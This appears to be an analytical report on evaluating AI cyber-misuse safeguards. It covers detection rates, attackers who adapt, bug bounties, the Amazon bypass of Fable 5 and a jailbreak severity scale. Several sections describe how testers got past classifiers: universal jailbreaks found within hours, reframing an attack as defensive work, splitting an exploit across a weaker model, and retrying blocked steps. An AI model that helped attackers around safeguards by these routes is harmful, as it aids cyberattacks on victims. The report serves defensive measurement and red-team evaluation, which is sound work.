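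Gambit published its findings in late February, about two months after the campaign began. Claims Journal reported then that the activity had lasted roughly a month. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026), written after Gambit released a technical report in April, says it lasted two and a half months, ending in mid-February. Even after someone discovers a campaign, it can take weeks to learn how much misuse it involved.

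In the Mexican case, Claude refused some of the attacker's requests but carried out thousands of commands, which gave the attacker enough help to continue. The safeguards therefore failed when measured by campaign, despite some successes when measured by request. A developer that reports 200 misses should say whether it means 200 requests, sessions or attackers.

Both campaigns predate Fable, so they can't show how well its classifiers work, but they illustrate how outside discoveries can serve as a second detector. If outside investigators find 20 campaigns on a developer's model and the developer already knew about 12, its detection rate is roughly 60%. Outsiders often start from a victim's network or stolen data rather than a transcript, so they are less likely to share the developer's blind spots. But they will probably find careless attackers more often, such as those who leave their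 conversations exposed, and those attackers may also be easier for the developer to catch.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how likely the search was to find a campaign if there was one. Suppose Anthropic had a 30% chance of detecting each campaign. If there had been eight, the chance of finding none would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%, which is slightly too high to rule out eight campaigns at the usual 95% level. If the chance of detecting each campaign were 90%, the chance of missing both of two campaigns would be only 1%. Fable had also been public for less than three months of the period, and the Mexican campaign took about two months to become public, so some misuse of Fable might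 not have come to light yet.

The number of known cases also rises when a developer searches harder. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the increase. If a developer raises its detection rate from 30% to 50% while the amount of misuse stays the same, it will find two thirds more cases.

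Anthropic identified those accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, which provide the two detectors that capture–recapture needs. But the combined total of 832 isn't enough for an estimate, which requires the number of accounts each method found and the number both found.

### Privacy, retention and reviewers' judgement

Reviewers can only sample conversations that the developer has kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explains that when Fable launched, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode agreements with some customers not to store their data. The stated purposes included catching misuse spread over many requests and new kinds of attack. Anthropic said it would log all human access to the data and delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

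A 30-day archive is long enough for reviewing a random sample, but it may be too short for reconstructing a campaign that is discovered late. If an attack began in early December and an outsider reported it on 24 February, the archive would reach back only to 25 January. Unless the developer had already set the earlier sessions aside as suspicious, it could not count how many of them the classifier missed.

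Reviewers don't have even those 30 days for customers exempt from the rule. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires data retention for the security professionals it approves, so that the company can monitor misuse. But organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention for their own internal security work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

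If 20% of unblocked sessions leave no record, the 152 misses in the earlier example would cover only the other 80%. The exempt customers may be more trustworthy than average, but attackers can steal their access. One campaign in Anthropic's September report ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach the model. The developer could still score unstored sessions automatically as they happen, but reviewers could not later check the scores for accuracy.

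Tang and colleagues assume that reviewers always judge correctly. Even a small error rate would badly distort the estimate for the larger group of unblocked sessions. If reviewers wrongly labeled one harmless session in 1,000 as harmful, they would report about ten false misses among 10,000 sessions. Each stands for 940 sessions, so the estimate would include about 9,400 false misses, and the classifier's estimated sensitivity would fall from 84% to about 8%.

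The developer can reduce these errors by having a second person check every session that the first reviewer calls harmful, since there will be few. But both reviewers read the same transcript, and they may both be unable to tell an intruder from a penetration tester. They may need to contact the customer or the owner of the system under attack, and some cases will remain unresolved. The developer could then calculate one estimate that counts the unresolved cases as misuse and another that leaves them out. In the larger group, a single unresolved case would make the two estimates differ by 940 misses.

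## How is a classifier tested against attackers who adapt?

An attacker can reword a request after a classifier blocks it. A labelled test set measures the classifier's sensitivity, or how often it catches dangerous requests, on a fixed set of requests. Against people who keep trying, sensitivity also depends on their effort, their skill and what they learn from each block.

Two tests of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave very different results, probably because only one involved developing a new attack. Both used the final launch version of its cyber safeguards. In one, a partner that Anthropic does not name sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable complied with none. In the other, experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, developed their own attack. Within a few hours,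 they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI may have asked easier questions, but the partner's results alone would have suggested a sensitivity of 100%.

### When an attacker keeps trying

Suppose a classifier blocks a share s of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who makes n attempts gets at least one through with probability

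1 − sⁿ

If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. If 1,000 attackers did this, the developer's log would contain about 99,000 triggers, which would look like evidence of strong protection. But about 1,000 requests would get through, and about 634 of the attackers would get at least one answer. The classifier's sensitivity would therefore be 99% when counted by request but only 37% when counted by attacker.

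A better classifier helps, but an attacker can cancel the gain by making more attempts. If the classifier blocks 99.9% of attempts, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to 63%.

The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after three blocks, an attacker's chance of succeeding before then is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3% per account. The attacker would need 33 or 34 accounts to get back to 63%. How hard it is to get that many accounts depends on how carefully the developer checks new customers and whether it can recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

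If 5% of harmless users' sessions trigger the classifier, independently of each other, a strict three-block rule would close 88% of their accounts within 100 sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more gradual approach, in which accounts that reach a set level of risk may go to automated and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then monitor these accounts more closely, block more of their requests or ban them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. An attacker's later attempts from the same account may therefore be less likely to succeed than the first.

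The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The table compares this case with three others. In all four, the classifier blocks about 99% of attempts if everyone makes 100.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attackers who succeed within 3 attempts | Attackers who succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 3% | 63% |
| 10% for one attacker in ten, zero for the rest | 2.7% | 10% |
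| 100% for one attacker in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |
| Rises steadily from 0.02% to 2% as each attacker learns | 0.1% | 64% |

Persistence matters less when attackers differ in skill, because the unskilled ones repeat ideas that never work, and more when attackers learn. If attackers can't continue from a new account, closing accounts early is especially effective against those who learn, because it stops them while their chances of success are still low.

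How fast attackers learn depends partly on the information the product gives them. Fable's blocks come with notices and refusal categories, which help harmless users understand why the answer changed but also let attackers see which attempts failed.

### Attacks with several steps

Many attacks take several steps, which protects the victim if every block forces the attacker to start again. Suppose a task has five steps and the classifier blocks 99% of attempts at each. The chance of getting through all five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. But if the attacker can retry only the blocked step, they need only five successes in total. That takes 500 attempts on average, and an attacker with 400 attempts has a 37% chance of finishing.

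A test that doesn't allow such retries can therefore make a classifier look far stronger than it is. Anthropic's main automated test allows them. The attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, tries to get another model to complete a short cyber task. It has up to 400 turns and can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start over when a classifier blocks it.

In June, this attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks. With their default safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The Opus scores support that interpretation, because the attacker could get most of the tasks done when the safeguards were weaker.

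Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some tasks were simple and dual-use. That may be right, but the figure comes from one attacker, Opus 4.7, which was limited to 400 turns and is weaker than the model it was attacking. A stronger or more persistent attacker could achieve more. In separate research on AI agents, AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changes how capable they appear.

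### Changes to the test

Anthropic ran the test again for Fable 5.1 in September and described the new model as "comparably robust" to Fable 5. Between the two tests, it removed two tasks that no longer worked in its improved test environment, added seven new ones and upgraded the model that checks whether a success was genuine. It also settled on eight runs for each model.

These changes mean that readers can't compare a September score with the 5% from June, because the score could change even if the classifier didn't. Suppose the June set had 20 tasks and the attacker completed one. If that task was one of the two removed, and the attacker failed all seven new ones, the score would fall to zero. If the task stayed and the attacker also completed two of the new ones, the score would rise to 3 out of 25, or 12%.

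Anthropic avoided this problem by also running the new test on Fable 5. The comparison between the two models in the September round is fair, except that Fable 5.1 has a narrower policy on source code. Using eight runs reduces the effect of luck in the attacker's choices.

### Other automated attackers

An attacker that the developer didn't build is less likely to reflect the developer's assumptions. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on various strategies, including techniques people had used in the company's public competitions. In a test of Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, Shade obtained useful information on two questions, both dual-use. If the questions are independent, zero successes on 100 harmful questions puts the upper limit on the success rate for such questions at 3%, by the rule of three.

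Gray Swan also gave Shade 24 code files, each with a known vulnerability. Shade got Fable to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic's policy allows, but Shade got no working exploits. Neither result includes the number of attempts Shade made, so we can't tell how much effort the safeguards withstood.

OpenAI reports that, for GPT-5.6, its automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws.

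| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards before the fixes | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards after the fixes | 0% |

The comparison without blocking matters because a jailbreak that gets past a classifier can still be of little use if its strange prompt makes the model worse at the task. This one hardly affected performance. The final 0% shows that OpenAI's fixes stopped this attack, but it gives little evidence of how long someone would need to find a different one, because OpenAI designed the fixes with this attack in mind.

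### Bug bounties and hired testers

Human testers can notice weaknesses that an automated attacker's training never covered. In a *bug bounty*, a company pays outsiders who find a flaw. Gray Swan and Anthropic ran two for Fable's cyber safeguards.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, but the safeguards were very similar. Opus 4.8 had the same second-stage classifier and a probe trained on the same data for the different model. By 5 June, the bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks represent roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attacks, possibly by the same person, succeeded on specific tasks, both among the simpler and more dual-use ones. In the private bounty, participants attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

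These results are encouraging, but participants worked under restrictions that many attackers would not face. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks much, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point after a block. In the five-step example, being unable to go back raises the number of attempts needed from 500 to billions. If Anthropic's estimate of the hours is right, attempts averaged only 36 seconds, so many were probably quick variations rather than sustained attacks.

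Hired testers can spend longer on a single problem. Before Fable 5's launch, the security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreak techniques on a ransomware task, without success. Its testers found that the classifiers reacted to suspicious words and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared. In September, the firm ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing an attacker could have used as a weapon. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, had some success on individual tasks but found no universal jailbreak.

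### Tests by the UK government

AISI has been more successful than the bounty participants, although it tested different systems under different conditions. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, in six hours. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in agentic tasks with many turns.

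OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version it received for further testing had a configuration error. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns. That is evidence that those known attacks no longer work, but an independent team that had just broken the system would have been well placed to find new ones.

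AISI's later work on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI published in July, suggests this concern is real. In each round of testing, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks every time, often within hours, and some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

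OpenAI gave AISI far more information than a real attacker would have. AISI could read the exact policy, the reasoning of the model that judged each exchange, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. An attacker with ordinary access would probably need longer than AISI did, but criminals and intelligence services can spend much more than a few hours.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. These safeguards may well stop many casual attackers, but they did not stop AISI, so a large increase in triggers does not prove that a system can withstand experts.

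### What a test without a success can rule out

The rule of three works for hours of effort as well as for numbers of attempts. If attackers succeed at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no success in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T.

| Test | Result | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours | One per 333 hours |
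| 10a Labs, ransomware task | No success in about 20 hours | One per 6.7 hours |
| Private bounty | No success in 2,000 submissions | One per 667 submissions |

The limit for the public bounty would still allow 30 universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours of attacks, and it depends on Anthropic's rough estimate of the hours participants spent. If they spent only 300 hours, the limit would be 100 in 10,000 hours. The limit from 10a Labs' 20 hours of testing on ransomware is much weaker, because a short test can't rule out slow attacks.

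In the public bounty, two task-specific jailbreaks succeeded in 1,000 hours, which suggests a rate of one per 500 hours. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 140 hours to one per 4,100.

These limits apply only to attackers who resemble the testers in skill, tools and patience. How the testing hours are divided also matters. Suppose beating the safeguards takes one person 40 hours of concentrated work. In 1,000 hours of testing, 1,000 people who each try for an hour will find nothing, but 25 people who each spend 40 hours may find several jailbreaks. A developer should therefore publish how long each participant worked as well as the total hours.

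Someone who finds a jailbreak can also publish it, after which other attackers may need only minutes to get past the classifier. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by including how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

### Measuring the time to first success

Because a classifier's sensitivity changes with attackers' effort, a developer could report how much time or money attackers need before they first succeed. Anthropic already describes its goal for Fable 5 partly in these terms. It expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it does not expect them to be perfect.

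AISI's test of Fable 5 shows why such a claim must specify what counts as success.

| Goal | Time AISI needed |
|---|---|
| Answers to single questions | A few hours |
| Several steps of a malicious agentic task, some of the time | About two more days |
| Reliable completion of long agentic tasks | Not achieved when Anthropic published the results |

The safeguards lasted hours or more than two days, depending on the goal. Statisticians would call the longer time *censored* because observation ended before the testers could reliably complete the goal, so we know only the minimum time needed.

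Leaving out censored attempts, meaning those that ended without success, makes a system look weaker than it is. Suppose eight teams attack a classifier. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours. Two give up, after 10 and 20 hours, and three reach the 40-hour limit without success. The successful teams took 17 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the time spent by the other five. Dividing all 201 hours by the three successes gives a better estimate of 67 hours per success, if the success rate is constant over time.

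Medical researchers often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which doesn't assume a constant rate. At each success, it counts only the teams still trying.

| Hours | Teams still trying | Teams that succeed | Estimated share of teams held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 73% × 3/4 = 55% |

After 40 hours, the classifier would have held off an estimated 55% of teams. A simple count gives 62.5%, or five of eight teams, because it treats teams that left early as if they had tried for the full 40 hours.

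This method assumes that the teams that left would have done about as well as those that stayed. If they left because they were making no progress, 55% is too low. The private Fable bounty had a similar problem. It was so difficult that Anthropic continued it as work paid by the hour, partly to keep participants engaged. Paying testers to finish an agreed number of hours makes the results easier to interpret.

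OpenAI already publishes something similar for GPT-6 Astra, measuring effort by the number of attempts. In one test, automated attackers change their strategy in response to the model's answers. When attackers get n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. A graph of the results shows how protection declines as attackers get more attempts, which a single percentage can't show. However, the test covers only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that guard it in normal use.

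OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a nearly 60% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage. According to OpenAI's system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier models. If the 91.5% comes from such prompts, an attacker who adapted to Astra would probably do better.

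For attacks that use many accounts, money may be a better measure than time. Suppose each account costs an attacker $50 and the developer closes it after three blocks. If the classifier blocks 99% of independent attempts, the attacker needs about 34 accounts on average, which cost $1,700. At 99.9%, the cost rises to about $16,700. The developer could also raise the cost by making accounts harder to get.

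How long testers take to break a system depends partly on what they already know. OpenAI says its regular red-teamers build up techniques from one launch to the next, so they may break a new system faster even if it is no weaker. AISI gave the opposite warning about its Fable 5 test. It had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so it cautioned against using the time it took as a measure of Fable's relative robustness. For these reasons, and because the tests had different goals, it would be a mistake to compare AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 with its few hours on Fable 5.

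A fairer comparison would randomly assign equally experienced teams to the two systems and give them the same tasks, access and time limit. Public reporting schemes can't replace this. Anthropic accepts reports of possible Fable jailbreaks through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, but these reports don't show how many hours other people spent without finding anything.

After a developer fixes a jailbreak, testers should start again with a new time limit and be free to try any approach. Replaying the old attack only checks whether the fix blocks that attack. The time testers take to find another jailbreak shows whether the fix made the system harder to break or only blocked one of many possible attacks.

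## Does a block prevent harm, and does a miss enable it?

A jailbreak may give an attacker nothing new, and a classifier may block a request without stopping the attack. A trigger count doesn't distinguish between blocking a request, keeping the person from getting help, and preventing the attack. After a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the attacker may still get a useful answer from Opus 4.8 through fallback. The attacker can also ask another company's model, use an ordinary hacking tool, or do the work by hand.

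Whether a block prevents harm or a miss enables it depends on *uplift*, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools and models already allow. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers ask a model for help, and 30% of them would succeed if they got it. The classifier blocks them all, but 600 find equally good help elsewhere, and 30% of those still succeed. The other 400 find no equally good help, and their success rate falls to 20%.

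| Outcome | Attackers, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the request | 1,000 |
| The attacker does not get the help anywhere | 400 |
| The block prevents a successful attack | 40 |

With the model, 300 attackers would have succeeded. Without it, 180 of the first group and 80 of the second still do. If N is the number of attackers blocked, p₁ their chance of success with the model and p₀ their chance with the best alternative, then

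attacks prevented = N(p₁ − p₀) = 1,000 × (30% − 26%) = 40

The uplift, p₁ − p₀, is four percentage points here, and it also limits the damage from misses. Letting all 1,000 requests through would have enabled 40 extra successful attacks, not 300. If the alternatives were as good as the model, the developer would still have logged 1,000 triggers but prevented no successful attacks.

A model can provide uplift without raising an attacker's chance of success. An intruder who could break into one company in a month without the model, and ten with it, gains a great deal even if the first break-in was certain either way.

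Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another only the alternatives to it, then comparing how many in each group complete the same task. But the alternatives improve while the study runs, and the participants may be more or less skilled than real attackers. The method is still unsettled; NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February.

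### The Amazon report and the export controls

In June 2026, a disagreement about uplift took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials that Thursday night to share a report by Amazon researchers. Axios's unnamed sources said the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat.

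On Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government was placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Amazon did not confirm having tested the models for jailbreaks.

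Anthropic had given the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and designed some of the first bug bounties. She describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got related help by asking for ordinary defensive work, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

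Anthropic describes the result in similar but slightly more serious terms, saying that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried to reproduce these results with weaker models. It found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. So Fable's uplift on these examples was about zero.

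Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that in the other cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This endorsement is notable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but it reached the public through Anthropic, the company under review. The description also applies to both the new safeguards and the old ones that researchers got past, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved protection.

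### A minor breach or a failed safeguard?

Anthropic regards the bypass as a minor breach of the safety margin and believes the researchers unlocked only routine defensive work. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company said a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a widely used model.

Moussouris goes further and argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need the model to find, fix and test flaws. Other security experts told CyberScoop that the research had not shown anyone reaching the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

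The government treated the episode as a failure that Anthropic had to repair. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as hoping that Anthropic "remediates the safety issue". This view has some merit. Anthropic had launched Fable with what it called its strongest safeguards ever, and about 1,000 hours of public bug-bounty work had produced no universal jailbreak. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that within days, researchers obtained help that the classifiers were set to refuse, using a method that Moussouris herself found easy.

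One of the outputs may also have fallen outside the safety margin. The policy Anthropic published in July classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. A script that tests a patch can be nearly identical to one that demonstrates an exploit, since both have to trigger the flaw. The output might therefore count as a serious miss when classified by activity, even though it adds hardly any uplift because Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

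The evidence supports Anthropic on the harm these outputs could have done, but it is weaker on what other people could have done with the technique. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find the same ones. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Fable, but the only tests it describes are on the flaws in the report. Checking that claim would require trying the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss.

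The new classifier's value depends on the same question. If the technique offers no uplift, blocking 99% of its uses prevents almost no attacks, and the main effect is the extra false alarms programmers noticed in July. If the technique also works on flaws only Fable can find, blocking 99% of its uses could prevent serious harm, at least from attackers who don't look for another way in. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The company did block it, but with the kind of drawback she expected.

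Suspending the model blocked every request from every user, so defenders lost its help too. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox. A block can increase harm if an intruder can get the same help from a weaker model while a defender relies on the stronger one.

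### Permitted pieces and whole tasks

A test of Fable 5.1 by the security firm Trajectory Labs shows how a classifier can follow its policy on every request while attackers still make progress. According to Anthropic, the testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required them to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability, in an isolated test environment.

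In 74 hours, the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the rule of three, this puts the upper limit for testers of this kind at about one such exploit per 25 hours. The testers did report 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and sorted these breaks as follows.

| Result | Candidate breaks |
|---|---|
| Finding and patching the flaw, which the policy allows | 1 |
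| Permitted requests, no working exploit | 6 |
| Permitted requests, exploit completed with a second, weaker model | 4 |

Tasks that a policy permits individually can add up to something it would prohibit. In all four completed exploits, the weaker model supplied the critical steps that weaponized the material. The testers also had to do a lot of manual work, and each approach succeeded only on its own task.

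The classifiers made no mistakes on individual requests in these ten sessions, because they let through only what the policy allows, but four tasks still ended in a working exploit. Neither count measures the uplift, since the testers might have succeeded with the weaker model alone. Anthropic predicts that less capable models would produce comparable results unaided, which is plausible for vulnerabilities with public documentation. Testing this prediction would require equally skilled testers to spend the same 74 hours with only the weaker model. Fable's permitted help probably added little if they also completed four exploits, but mattered a great deal if they completed none.

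The whole task is a better unit of measurement than the single request because some steps of an attack matter more than others. Suppose an attack takes ten requests, and the attacker could do nine of the steps with free tools but needs the model for the tenth. A classifier that blocks those nine requests and misses the tenth has a per-request sensitivity of 90% but does not prevent the attack, while one that blocks only the tenth stops the attack with a sensitivity of 10%.

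Counting completed tasks also changes how we should judge a late trigger. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged nearly every attempt, but after an average of 27 turns. Instead of recording each flag as a success, a tester who counts completed tasks would give the unfinished work to a weaker model and see whether it could complete the exploit.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the Amazon episode, Anthropic published a draft of the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get its level.

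| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | The technique takes an attacker further beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | An attacker can obtain the technique more easily |

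A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

The scale assigns a low capability gain to unreliable output. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker can't pick them out without the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

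Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021 and affected a huge number of systems. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw.

By this rule, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if its uplift was zero in general. But the assessor has to score the technique, and the outputs in a report are only a sample of what it can produce. An assessor who looked only at findings that weaker models can reproduce could give a zero to a technique that would also find a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell.

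The zero rule has another weakness when several companies' models have the same ability. Suppose five models would all answer a dangerous request that no other tool can handle. Each model has zero uplift over the other four, so a jailbreak of any one of them would be CJS-0. Yet if all five companies blocked the request, attackers would lose the help. Anthropic's choice of baseline makes sense for a company deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak of its own model, because it can't control what its competitors allow. A government could reasonably choose a different baseline, since it can influence all the companies under its authority. But it can do little about models that anyone can download, and Moussouris expects many of those to catch up with Fable within months.

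### Weighting misses by harm

Ordinary sensitivity counts every harmful request equally, so a high figure can hide the misses that matter most. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests include 990 minor ones, each with a weight of 1, and ten severe ones, each with a weight of 1,000. *Harm-weighted sensitivity* is the total weight of the requests that the classifier blocks, divided by the total weight of all harmful requests. Here the total weight is

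990 × 1 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,990

| Requests the classifier blocks | Sensitivity | Harm-weighted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 990 minor ones, no severe ones | 99% | 9% |
| No minor ones, all ten severe ones | 1% | 91% |
| 90% of each kind | 90% | 90% |

A classifier that blocks all the minor requests and none of the severe ones has a sensitivity of 99% but prevents only 9% of the harm. Sensitivity equals the share of harm prevented when the classifier catches both kinds at the same rate. Severe requests are probably harder to catch, because the attackers who can do the most damage tend to be skilled and have good reason to disguise what they want. If so, sensitivity would be higher than the share of harm prevented.

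The weights should include uplift as well as damage. Ransomware can shut down a hospital, but a request for ransomware that any older model would write deserves a low weight, because blocking it changes little. A request to find an unknown flaw in hospital software may deserve a high weight even if it looks like routine research.

Nobody knows the right weights, and the result depends heavily on them. The severity scale, which rates jailbreaks rather than requests, could serve as a rough guide, but "several times" more serious per level is imprecise. If each level is ten times worse than the last, CJS-4 is 1,000 times worse than CJS-1, as in the example. If each level is five times worse, the ratio is only 125, and the classifier that misses all ten severe requests prevents 44% of the harm instead of 9%. A developer could calculate the figure for several sets of weights and check whether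 the conclusion changes.

A test set also needs many severe requests. Even if a classifier blocks all 1,000 requests in the example, including the ten severe ones, its true miss rate on severe requests could be as high as 26%, so it could let through almost a quarter of the harm.

### Does Fable 5.1 add anything to Opus 4.8?

Anthropic concludes, without using weights, that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Its reasoning is that the classifiers triggered consistently in every cyber capability test, leaving Opus 4.8 to answer.

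This is the right kind of argument, because it concerns what a user can do with the whole product, including fallback. It also matters because attackers would gain a good deal if the classifiers failed. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131.

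The tests that Anthropic describes consist of open requests to build an exploit, run code without permission or take control of a program, which are exactly the requests the classifiers are trained to recognise. They are good evidence that Fable 5.1 offers no uplift to people who ask plainly, but much weaker evidence about people who leave their goal unstated, as the Trajectory testers did. For that second group, the argument has to rely on the tests with attackers who adapt.

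Fable 5.1 also answers some cyber requests itself, including the searches of source code that its policy allows. Any uplift from those answers would result from the policy rather than from a miss, and it may be small. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5 at 79.4%. It was clearly better only at the next stage, exploitation, where it got the top score on 17 targets and Opus 5 did on four. These figures don't include Opus 4.8, so they can't confirm or refute Anthropic's comparison, but they suggest that the newer model's main advantage is in work that the classifiers block.

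Late triggers could create some uplift too. If Fable works on a task for 27 turns before the classifier stops it, Opus 4.8 may take over a half-finished exploit that it could not have started. It could then score higher than it would if it began the task alone. Anthropic gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, because it considers them nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Publishing both sets of scores would show how close they are.

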